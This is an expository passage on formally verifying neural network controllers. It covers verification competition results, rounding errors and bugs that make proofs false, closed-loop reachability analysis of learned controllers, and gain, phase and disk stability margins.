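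Each ACAS Xu question had a limit of 116 seconds, so questions that once took days now take under two minutes. Of the 186 answers, 139 were proofs and 47 were counterexamples, so the networks violate some of the properties they were tested on. On cersyve, CORA gave eleven correct answers and one wrong one, and the penalty for the wrong answer brought its total to −40 points and its score to zero.

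These controllers are small. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights and constants each, and the drone benchmark has 275. The tools still leave many questions unanswered for image classifiers with thousands of inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered 129 of 200 questions on one set of colour photographs and 125 of 200 on small vision transformers, a more complicated type of network. Size alone does not determine whether a question can be answered. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered all 18 questions about a network with 138 million weights, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to change.

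The next edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026, with 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN came first, as in every edition since 2021. Vibecheck, a newcomer that the AI system Claude Code wrote over two months under human direction, came second, and PyRAT came third. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and never splits, came ninth, ahead of four other tools. The organisers also introduced a richer language for properties, which can relate several networks or several runs of the same network. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks and one on adaptive cruise control exist only in that language.

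### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers assume the network computes exactly, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for cases where rounding makes a proof false for a certifier of image classifiers. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. It declares a classification safe if the winning score leads every other score by more than this constant times the allowed deviation. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier, and it computes with exact fractions, so only the network's rounding could make its results wrong.

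A first search found false certificates on all three networks tested, but only for deviations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual deviation sizes, ordinary test images produced none. Murray then altered the network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. The two changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but in the network's 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the subtraction leaves rounding errors larger than the small differences between scores. Accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change to a network for colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of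 those issued.

Murray's repair requires the winning score to lead by the original amount plus a bound on the rounding error, and that bound must hold for every input within the allowed deviation. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per image and approves almost as many images as before on most networks. It approved noticeably fewer colour photographs, but measuring the network's rounding at higher precision recovered most of the lost approvals. The theory covers networks of ReLUs and similar units, and a proof assistant has checked it, but the program that applies it is unverified.

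Rounding errors are less of a danger when a cooperative team trained the controller than when an attacker could have altered its weights. Slack in the proof also helps. For example, if the verifier shows that a steering command stays below 9.9 degrees and the limit is 10, errors of a thousandth of a degree do no harm. But someone must first bound those errors, and a proof about a run of unlimited length must allow for them at every step.

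Rounding also makes counterexamples ambiguous. In 2025 the competition's organisers found some that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they scored the results a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. On one set of photographs, 19 of NNV's 190 "proved" answers then counted as errors, and NNV dropped from first place to a score of zero. A tolerance can itself cause mistakes by allowing a counterexample to a true property. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to lie exactly inside the box. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

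### Errors in the verifier

The certifier that Murray tested was correct in exact arithmetic. Most verifiers are large programs without any such guarantee, and a bug can make them declare a false property proved. The competition's 2025 SoundnessBench tests for such bugs. Every question has a counterexample that ordinary searches struggle to find, so any "proved" answer probably comes from a bug. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned "proved" for 12 others, and CORA found none and returned "proved" for 18. The official ranking gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for their "proved" answers, and only the second scoring penalised them.

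On ordinary benchmarks the true answer is usually unknown, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The error counts are therefore minimums. In the second scoring, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong answers on the regular track, PyRAT had 2, and NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA had between 17 and 20 each. SobolBox had 437, but it works by sampling, and its developers acknowledge that its "proved" answers are not sound.

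To guard against bugs, a verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. For the network with a peak of 0.5, the proof would consist of the cut at 0, the fact that both units are off on the left, and the slope of one half on the right. The checker only has to confirm that the two pieces cover the box and that the arithmetic in each is right. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the cut or the slope, so bugs in the search cannot produce a false certificate. For larger networks the proof may contain many thousands of pieces, but each check remains simple. Kaulen and colleagues cite several research groups working on such proofs and list making them compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition.

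Running two independently written verifiers is easier to arrange today, though it helps less if both share a bounding library. Another check, which the 2026 entrant ACT performs, is to run the network on sample inputs and see whether every value falls within the computed bounds. This can expose a bug but cannot show that there are none.

### Counterexamples that do no harm

A verifier can also correctly report a violation of a property that is too strict. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 0 that already resembles a 6. Alpha-beta-CROWN finds a slightly altered version that the network classifies as a 6. This violates the requirement that the answer must not change, but a person might well read the altered image as a 6 too.

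To estimate how often counterexamples are harmless, the researchers collected them from networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. They used a panel of other networks in place of a human expert and counted a label as reasonable if about 30% of the panel chose it. By that test, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4%) were harmless. When the researchers checked the results for one network of each type by eye, their corrections raised the share to about 11% for digits and 6% for photographs. The panel is therefore a rough substitute for a person and seems to miss more harmless cases than it wrongly counts as harmless.

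These errors are cautious, since a harmless counterexample never makes an unsafe network look safe. It does lower the margin, because bisection stops at the smallest counterexample even if it is harmless. Afzal and colleagues therefore allowed the network to give any label the panel considered reasonable for the original image. For one digit-classification network, this raised the number of images with a proof from 294 to 307, and manual inspection found that about 3% of the remaining counterexamples were harmless.

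A controller can also violate a property without creating a serious hazard. Another ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that violates it might order an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance but much less serious than a collision. Most counterexamples in the study remained genuine after inspection, so an engineer cannot dismiss them as a group. To tell whether a controller's counterexample matters, the engineer can follow what the aircraft does after the command.

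### A bounded command and a safe path

An open-loop proof bounds how far a single command can shift, but the plant responds to a sequence of commands, and small errors in each may add up. The two controllers from the earlier sensor example show how misleading the open-loop bound can be. One commands −0.7 times its measurement and the other −0.25 times. If the sensor is wrong by up to 0.2, a verifier can prove that the first network's command shifts by at most 0.14 and the second's by at most 0.05. By that measure, the second network looks almost three times as robust.

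The ranking of the two networks reverses in closed loop, as their sensor-error margins of 0.357 and 0.1 imply. If both start at x = 0 with a sensor that always reads 0.2 too low, the first network keeps x below 0.28. With the second, x passes the limit of 0.5 at the fourteenth step, although all fourteen of the network's commands are within the proved bound.

ACAS Xu has the same gap. A proof about one piece of advice does not establish that the aircraft will miss each other, because each turn changes the geometry of the encounter and the previous advice determines which of the 45 networks acts next. Sasaki et al. likewise note that VNN-COMP concentrates on open-loop properties, while their own category of ARCH-COMP, a separate competition, tests tools on dynamical systems with networks inside them. At every step, those tools have to propagate the bounds through the plant's equations as well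 as the network's layers.

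## How far can the whole control loop be followed when conditions deviate?

Reachability analysis follows a closed loop through time for every allowed starting state and deviation at once. It begins with a set of possible states, computes a set that encloses every state the loop could reach one control step later, and repeats this up to a chosen final time, called the horizon. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the safety requirement holds up to the horizon for every starting state and deviation in the analysis.

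### Enclosing every path

Suppose a gust w is added to the earlier plant, so that the next x is 1.2x + u + w, and the network commands u = −0.7x. The state starts between −0.4 and 0.4, each gust is between −0.1 and 0.1, and x must stay within ±0.5. Each step halves x and then shifts it by at most 0.1. The reachable set, meaning all the states the loop can be in at a given time, therefore extends to ±0.3 after one step, ±0.25 after two and ±0.225 after three, and it always stays well within the limit.

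Those sets are exact, but for most plants and networks nobody can compute them, so programs compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why this is sound. The first enclosure contains every starting state. If one enclosure contains every state reachable at its step, and the next contains every successor of the states in it, then the next contains every state reachable one step later, and so on to the horizon. Their program answers "PROVEN" or "UNKNOWN". Like any failed proof, "UNKNOWN" does not show that the loop is unsafe.

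The program treats a gust as a new input that can take any allowed value at each step, so the proof covers gusts in any pattern. An uncertain parameter, such as a mass, has one unknown value for the whole run, so the engineer adds it to the state as a variable that never changes. If the growth factor a is uncertain, the state becomes the pair (x, a), with next x = ax + u and next a = a. Because a and x are now both state variables, their product makes even a linear plant nonlinear.

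The bound on x depends on whether the disturbance is treated as constant or as changing between steps. Suppose a stronger network commands −1.7x, so that the next x is −0.5x + w, and the loop starts at zero. If w is an unknown constant of magnitude at most 0.1, x is within 0.05 of zero after two steps, because the second step undoes part of the first. If w can change sign between steps, x can reach 0.15 in the same two steps. Treating a constant disturbance as a new input at each step is safe but gives a looser bound than necessary, while treating a changing disturbance as constant omits some of the disturbances the plant will meet from the proof.

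### Why the enclosures grow

In the gust example, suppose a program bounds the plant and the controller separately. With x between −0.4 and 0.4, the term 1.2x lies within ±0.48, the command within ±0.28 and the gust within ±0.1. These add up to a bound of ±0.86 after one step, which already exceeds the limit of 0.5, and repeating the calculation gives ±1.73 after two steps. The true bounds are ±0.3 and ±0.25. The separate bounds are too large because they include cases that cannot happen, such as the plant starting at 0.4 while the controller responds to −0.4. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) warns against computing the two terms separately and adding the sets.

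Enclosures also grow when their shape does not suit the motion. For example, suppose a plant with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, starting from a square that reaches from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from −1.41 to 1.41. If the program rotates that box and encloses the result in another upright box, the new box reaches from −2 to 2, although the true set is the original square again. The enclosure's area is four times too large after two steps and 256 times too large after a full turn. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It occurs here even though the plant is not unstable, because at each step the program treats the unreachable corners of the previous box as reachable.

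Splitting the starting set helps here too, but each added state variable multiplies the number of pieces. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces the computation somewhat by also working backward from the end of the run. Most research has gone into computing tighter enclosures.

### Keeping the links between variables

A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In the gust example, the starting state is 0.4α. The plant term is then 0.48α and the command is −0.28α. Because both contain α, the program can add them to get 0.2α. Each gust adds 0.1 times a new factor, β in the first step and γ in the second. After the second step the state is 0.1α + 0.05β + 0.1γ, which is at most 0.25, the exact answer. A rotated square is also a zonotope, so the rotating plant causes no growth. However,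 every gust adds a direction, and after many steps the program has to merge some of them, which brings back part of the error.

Nonlinear plants bend sets into curved shapes, which zonotopes can't match exactly because their sides are flat. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of factors, such as α² or αβ, so its sides can curve. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant.

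A Taylor model encloses a function with a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. It suits continuous time because the polynomial can include time as a variable, so it covers every moment within a step. To find a valid interval, the program guesses one, puts it through the equations of motion and checks that the result falls inside the guess. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, note that earlier tools typically turned the Taylor model into plain intervals before bounding the network, which discards the links between variables. Their tool, DiffReach, keeps the linear part intact when it bounds the network.

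Polynomial enclosures can be far too wide when the set of inputs is wide. Xie and Alanwar enclosed the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times wider than the true range, because the Taylor series around zero converges only for x within 0.2 of zero. The Chebyshev enclosure, which is fitted to the whole interval rather than its centre, was 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Similar terms occur in gravity models and in controllers that switch smoothly between modes. On some of those loops, replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev ones changed the result from "UNKNOWN" to "PROVEN".

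A third approach treats the whole run as one deep network. It extends the linear bounds used on a network's layers back through every step to the starting state and each disturbance, so the program never has to enclose the intermediate states in boxes. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic reachability, and calls computing one step at a time concrete reachability. Shen and Chou compared joint bounds with DiffReach's step-by-step bounds over ten steps. The joint bounds were slightly tighter but took about 100 times as long to compute, partly because DiffReach runs on faster code.

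With careful bookkeeping, the number of state variables is less of an obstacle than it used to be. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds to enclose 100 steps of six coupled quadrotors with a total of 72 state variables. The position ranges averaged 1.37 times the width of those from 100,000 sampled runs. Long horizons remain harder. In a test on a single quadrotor with horizons up to five times longer than usual, 42% of the continuous-time enclosures grew without bound, and splitting the starting angles reduced this to 24%.

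### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which applies the linear bounds and splitting used in network verifiers to the whole control loop. Those verifiers include bounds for standard operations such as ReLU, but a plant's equations often combine several variables, for example by multiplying a car's speed by the cosine of its heading.

The program first lays a grid over the values such a plant term can take and computes an upper and a lower bound at each grid point. It then places one flat surface above all the upper bounds and another below all the lower ones, so the verifier can treat the term like a unit in the network. Chaining the time steps gives one large graph, whose inputs are the starting state and a separate disturbance for each step.

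CLIPPER begins with the concrete calculation, which takes little computation and bounds the state in a box after each step. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER computes joint bounds back to the start, and if these are still too loose, it splits the problem. A network verifier can split the input or a ReLU, but CLIPPER can also split the state partway through a run, such as at step 15, and tighten every plant bound that depends on it. On two test problems with a limit of 96 pieces, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting state.

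Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on neural-control problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, the closed-loop competition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes that edition. The test covered 12 instances from the nine benchmarks, out of the competition's 12, that CLIPPER supports. Akinwande and colleagues replaced each continuous plant with a discrete-time approximation, and five other tools ran on the same approximations.

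CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances. It proved the requirement in six of the eight instances where it holds, and computed enclosures for the other four, where sampled runs indicated the requirement is false. CORA solved eight instances, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify four each. No tool solved the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, or the spacecraft docking problem.

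Counting only proofs of true requirements, CLIPPER leads CORA by six to five. The extra proof is for a benchmark in which a controller turns a rigid body with six state variables. CORA was faster on three of the problems that both tools proved, and its final enclosures were the tightest on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. CLIPPER's enclosures are probably looser because it reports its results as boxes, which fit the reachable states loosely when a vehicle turns. CLIPPER's advantage is much clearer over the older tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which solve the loop as an exact optimisation problem over similar plant bounds. On a car model with a 500-unit controller, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly took 66 minutes and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours.

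The same test shows that most of the looseness in these problems came from the plant. CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating how much it would tighten the result, and it never split a unit of the network. In the car model, only seven of the 500 ReLUs could be either on or off in the first pass.

### The competition in continuous time

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition, in which four tools analysed the same 12 benchmarks in continuous time. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach held each command constant until the next control update, as a real digital controller would. Immrax modelled the network as responding continuously.

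| Benchmark | What varies besides the start | Continuous time, July 2026 | CLIPPER, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Nothing | Proved by all four tools | Proved |
| TORA, a cart on a spring: stay in bounds | Nothing | Proved by three | Proved |
| TORA: reach a target, two controllers | Nothing | Proved by all four | False |
| Unicycle, a simple car | Small error in acceleration | Proved by three | Proved |
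| VerticalCAS, collision avoidance | Pilot's acceleration | False for some climb rates | Not tested |
| Single pendulum | Nothing | Proved by three; false for immrax | False |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | Nothing | One proved, one false | Not tested |
| Airplane | Nothing | False | False |
| Attitude control | Nothing | Proved by three | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Nothing | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach | No result |
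| Spacecraft docking | Nothing | No proof from the full start set | No result |
| Navigation, two controllers | Nothing | Both proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach | Both proved |
| CartPole | Nothing | CORA, from a smaller start set | Not tested |

At least one tool settled each of the 12 benchmarks as stated, except docking and CartPole. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear requirement. The permitted speed rises linearly with the distance to the other spacecraft, but speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of squared state variables. In CartPole, the controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds and the system must be steady after eight seconds, so the enclosures can grow over 400 control steps before the check begins.

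The time needed for a proof varied widely between tools and between controllers. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. The Navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one of them trained on sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers.

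### Mostly margins over the start

Ten of the benchmarks vary only the starting state. In the cruise control problem, for example, the initial gap between the cars ranges from 79 to 100 metres, but the lead car always brakes the same way and the air drag is fixed. A proof therefore covers deviations in the starting state, but not a heavier car or a slippery road. No benchmark varies a parameter of the plant, even though adding one as a constant state is routine.

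Unicycle is the only benchmark with a continuous range of disturbances. The car's acceleration can be wrong by up to 0.0001, which changes the speed by at most 0.001 over the ten-second run. The target allows the final speed to vary by 0.3 in either direction, so the certified disturbance has a tiny effect compared with the variation allowed. JuliaReach also modelled the error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

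VerticalCAS lets the pilot choose among several accelerations after most advisories, and the requirement must hold for every choice. The tools simplified this by always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For three of the four initial climb rates, the second rule led to a violation, which refutes the requirement. For the fourth, the requirement held under both rules, but a proof for each rule does not cover a pilot who mixes them.

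Some of the competition's failed proofs still give useful margins. CORA proved CartPole with every starting range shrunk to 40% of its declared size, so the certified margin over starts is at least 0.4 of the declared range. JuliaReach proved docking with the full range of starting positions and half the range of speeds. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach proved only 1% of the declared range, while CORA proved all of it for the same controller, so the difference comes entirely from the tools. An engineer could find a margin over mass or wind by bisecting on the size of its range, as for a network's inputs.

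### Time steps and horizons

The competition and the CLIPPER study disagree on three instances. Both TORA target problems and the single pendulum are proved in continuous time but false in CLIPPER's discrete version, which uses forward Euler integration. This method assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step lasts for the whole step. For a weight on a spring, each half-second Euler step makes the swings about 12% larger, so they triple over the ten steps of the TORA problem, whereas the real cart's swings do not grow this way.

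The step size also casts doubt on one of the proofs. For the TORA problem of staying in bounds, Akinwande and colleagues list a step of one second. With that step, a cart that starts in the middle of the permitted range is at −2.65 after three steps, beyond the limit of −2, whatever the controller commands. CLIPPER and four other tools still report a proof, so the runs presumably used a shorter step.

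Xie and Alanwar describe how to extend a discrete-time proof to the real plant. At each step, the program must bound the difference between the approximation and the true motion and add that bound to the enclosure. This covers only the sampling instants, so a further enclosure must cover the time between them, when a robot could clip the corner of an obstacle and be clear of it by the next sample. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach do both in the competition, which is one reason a proof there is stronger than the same verdict on an Euler model.

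The controller's timing also matters. The single pendulum satisfies its requirement when the network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a violation when the network responds continuously. The update rate is therefore as much a part of a certificate's claim as the size of the gusts.

Each of these proofs also covers only a finite horizon, from 0.4 seconds for one double pendulum to 40 seconds for docking. The cruise control proof ends after five seconds, when the lead car is still braking and moving at about 23 metres per second. A finite horizon may be enough for a landing roll, which ends when the aircraft stops. A controller that has to hold a lane indefinitely needs a proof for all time, which relies on a function of the state rather than on following each step.

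### Loops with a camera

When a camera supplies the measurements, the analysis also needs a network that generates images from the state, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to such a system, an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed. A generator turns the distance and four extra numbers into an image, and a convolutional network chooses the braking force. The four numbers represent variation in the picture and can change at every step.

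Cai, Fan and Bak had studied the same system in 2025. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, used simulation to find unsafe ones, and tried to prove the rest safe by combining up to three control steps into one network. That left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them using 120 hours of graphics processor time. The other 2,752, more than a quarter of the grid, remain undecided.

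Nearly all of the new proofs appear to come from a simple argument about stopping distance. If drag alone would stop the car before the obstacle, the cell is safe whatever the network does. Such a proof is valid, but it gives no evidence about the camera or the controller. Following the images through the loop seems to have settled only 11 cells that this argument did not.

The four extra numbers are also limited to 0.01 each, so the images in the analysis vary little at a given distance. As with LinearizeNN, the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which may not include fog, glare or a dirty lens.

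## How are gain, phase and delay margins established for a neural controller?

Reachability analysis follows a loop only up to a chosen final time. Gain, phase and delay margins, which are older and come from linear control design, have no such time limit. They measure how much stronger, weaker or later the plant's response can become before the loop goes unstable. Aviation standards set minimum values for such margins, so a neural controller that replaces a conventional one is subject to a requirement written for linear systems.

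### Gain, phase and delay in a linear loop

A linear system turns a sine wave into another of the same frequency. It multiplies the wave's size by a factor called the gain and shifts its timing by an angle called the phase, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. Both depend on the frequency. The loop response L combines the responses of the plant and the controller, so it gives the total gain and phase shift after one trip round the loop. If L equals −1 at some frequency, a wave of that frequency returns at its original size but half a cycle late. Because the controller acts against the error, this wave reinforces itself, and the loop keeps oscillating.

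The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers quote gains in decibels (dB), 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so 6 dB is a factor of about 2. The phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A time delay adds phase lag in proportion to frequency, so the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency, in radians per second, at which the loop's gain is 1. If the gain is 1 at several frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest of the resulting values.

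Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, use this example:

L(s) = 25 / (s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10)

Here s is the frequency multiplied by the imaginary unit j. The gain can rise by a factor of 3.6 (11 dB), or the phase can lag by 29.1 degrees. The phase limit occurs at 1.78 radians per second, so the loop tolerates a delay of about 0.29 seconds.

Aircraft need gain and phase margins because no design model matches the real dynamics exactly and every flight computer adds some delay. The usual minimum is 6 dB of gain and 45 degrees of phase in the worst flight condition. For piloted military aircraft, the requirement is in SAE's *Aerospace – Flight Control Systems* (AS94900). The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), which replaced a 1975 specification, refers designers of new aircraft to the SAE standard. *Stability Margins of Neural Network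 Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) notes that FAA rules for large aeroplanes also use gain and phase margins.

These figures are adequate only at frequencies where the design model is fairly accurate. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that agree with a simple model at low frequencies but vary widely in gain and phase at higher ones. A loop that responds quickly enough to reach those higher frequencies needs larger margins.

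### Two good margins and a fatal combination

A real plant can differ from its model in gain and phase at once. The loop above stays stable under a 260% gain increase alone or a 29-degree phase lag alone, but a 23% gain increase combined with a 23-degree phase lag destabilises it.

Seiler and colleagues also constructed a more extreme loop. It has a phase margin of 45 degrees and stays stable if its gain alone falls to 0.2 or rises to 2.1 times nominal, so it meets the usual requirement. But a 10% gain increase combined with a lag of only 5 degrees is enough to make it unstable, as can be calculated from its formula. Older controllers had too few adjustable parameters to combine good separate margins with such weakness to simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Neural networks are a very rich class of controllers, and computer optimisation over a rich class can raise both separate margins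 while weakening the loop against joint changes.

The disk margin covers both changes together. A complex number f can represent them, with its length as the gain and its angle as the phase, and f = 1 means no change. The set of allowed changes is

D(α, σ) = all f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ) with |δ| < α

where δ is any complex number smaller than α. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the set. The skew σ makes the set allow more gain increase than decrease, or the reverse. In general, the gain can vary between these limits:

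lowest gain = (2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ))

highest gain = (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ))

With σ = 0, the gain can rise or fall by a factor of up to (2 + α)/(2 − α), and the guaranteed phase margin is 2 arctan(α/2).

| Symmetric disk margin α | Gain can vary between | In decibels | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.353 | 0.70 and 1.43 | 3.1 dB | 20° |
| 0.667 | 0.50 and 2.00 | 6.0 dB | 37° |
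| 0.828 | 0.41 and 2.41 | 7.7 dB | 45° |

A disk margin that guarantees a 6 dB gain margin guarantees a phase margin of only 37 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires an α of about 0.83, which raises the guaranteed gain margin to 7.7 dB. The extreme loop passes the separate tests but has a disk margin of only about 0.13.

The calculation uses the small-gain idea that a loop is stable if every signal comes back smaller than it left. The loop reaches the edge of instability when fL = −1. For the symmetric disk, this is the same as (S − ½)δ = 1, where S = 1/(1 + L). If |(S − ½)δ| is less than 1 at every frequency, the equation has no solution. The disk margin α is therefore 1 divided by the largest value of |S − ½|. In the first example, that value is 2.18, at 1.94 radians per second, so α is 0.46. This guarantees a gain margin from 0.63 to 1.59 and a phase margin of 25.8 degrees. Both are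 smaller than the margins calculated separately because they allow for gain and phase changing together.

### A network's gain depends on the size of the signal

A linear controller has the same gain for small and large signals, but a network usually does not. In the earlier small loop, the network commands −0.7x, limited to ±1, so the loop is linear near zero. Its margins there are excellent. It stays stable for gains between 0.286 and 3.14 times nominal, with a phase margin of 56 degrees and a disk margin of 1.03. The delay margin is 1.6 steps, so the loop stays stable with a delay of one step but not two.

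None of this holds for large x. At x = 5 the linear formula would give a command of −3.5, but the network limits it to −1, which is 0.286 times that value. This reduction equals the whole gain margin, so the state never returns if it starts above 5. If x must return from every start up to 4, the actuator can lose only 20% of its strength, or 1.9 dB, instead of 71%.

Linearising the loop around a steady condition gives local margins. *Control of a Tail-Sitter VTOL UAV Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) does this for a drone at cruising speeds from 1 to 10 metres per second. For one direction of motion, it reports a gain margin of 44.3 dB and a delay margin of 25.3 seconds. These margins apply to small departures from steady cruise. If the drone responded to a gust 25 seconds late, it could already be far outside the range where the linear model holds.

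Simulation can include the nonlinearity. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) describes a test that multiplies a learned autopilot's command by an increasing factor until the loop goes unstable. The test is then repeated with a delay. The phase margin in degrees is 360 times the delay times the frequency of the resulting oscillation. At altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, the autopilot's gain margin exceeded 6 dB and its phase margin exceeded 45 degrees. The stable runs do not prove a lower bound on either margin, because a different manoeuvre might go unstable at a smaller factor or delay.

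### One inequality for a whole class of plants

Junnarkar and colleagues prove a lower bound by extending the disk margin to neural controllers. They replace the number δ with an unknown system whose output energy is at most α² times its input energy. This system can be nonlinear and change over time, so the class of perturbations is wider than fixed changes in gain and phase.

The proof separates the loop into a linear part and the pieces that are not linear or not known. For each of these pieces it uses only a quadratic constraint, an inequality between the piece's input v and its output w. The common activation functions, ReLU and tanh (a smooth curve that levels off at ±1), always give an output between zero and their input. Therefore

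w(v − w) ≥ 0

For the unknown part of the plant, the limit on energy gives

∫ (α²v² − w²) dt ≥ 0

over any period that begins when the run starts.

A solver then looks for a function V that measures how far the state x is from rest. It has the form V = xᵀXx, where X is a matrix of adjustable numbers that makes V positive everywhere except at zero. The solver also chooses non-negative weights λ, one for each constraint, such that

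(rate of change of V) + λ₀(α²v₀² − w₀²) + the sum of 2λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

for every possible state and every possible w. The subscript 0 refers to the unknown part of the plant, and each i to one activation function. Since the added terms cannot be negative in total over a run, V can never exceed its starting value, and the state cannot run away. All the terms are quadratic, so the condition is a single matrix inequality. A solution covers every plant in the class at once, without simulating any of them.

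For a given α, the solver either finds X and the weights or fails. Bisection on α then gives the largest value it can certify. The true margin may be larger, because the proof covers every function that satisfies the constraints, not only the network's activation functions. These include a function that always outputs zero, so if the plant is unstable without control and all commands pass through activation functions, no proof of this kind can succeed for every state.

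A proof for a limited region can use a tighter constraint. In the small example, for x up to 4, the command is always between 0.357 and 1 times −0.7x. Stability requires a factor of only 0.286, so a proof is possible even with the 20% allowance for a weaker actuator. The earlier method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak finds such regions. The controllers that Junnarkar and colleagues use can also compute part of the command directly from the measurement, without an activation function, and this linear path can stabilise the plant everywhere.

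### Training within the certified set

A reward for good performance may push the network towards a smaller margin. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore alternate reinforcement learning with certification. After each training step, the program tries to prove that the controller has the required disk margin with its new weights. If the proof succeeds, training continues; otherwise, the program moves the weights to the nearest point in a set of controllers that it can certify.

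The second case is difficult because the inequality contains products of the network's weights with the unknown entries of X and with the λ values. Optimising them all together is not a convex problem, so a solver may get stuck far from the best answer. If the weight λ₀ on the plant's uncertainty stays fixed, a change of variables removes most of these products and gives a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. The method solves this program to find a workable X, then searches for the nearest controller that this X certifies.

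The researchers tested the method in simulation on a flexible rod one metre long, mounted on a cart. The controller measures the position of the rod's tip and pushes the cart to bring everything to rest with little force. The required disk margin was 0.353, which guarantees 3 dB and 20 degrees, well below the aviation figures. They compared four kinds of controller, with three training runs for each:

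| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Average reward, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedforward network | None | About 3,000 |
| Recurrent network, which has memory | None | About 3,000 |
| Recurrent network with certification | 0.353 | About 2,250 |
| Linear controller with certification | 0.353 | About 1,500 |

The guarantee reduced the recurrent network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still did 50% better than a linear controller with the same guarantee. The study does not give the margins of the uncertified networks, so those networks may already have had some of the robustness that came with the certified network's lower reward.

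The proof also concerns a simpler plant than the simulated one, with a rigid rod and no 20-newton limit on the force. The disk margin does not cover this difference, although covering such differences is its purpose when a controller is designed, as is normal, on a simplified model. Calculating from the masses in the paper, a very rapid push on the cart moves the flexible rod's tip in the opposite direction to the rigid model's, and about an eighth as far. The certified class allows only responses of 0.70 to 1.43 times the rigid one, with no reversal. The certificate therefore does not explain the good simulation results, which are evidence from testing.

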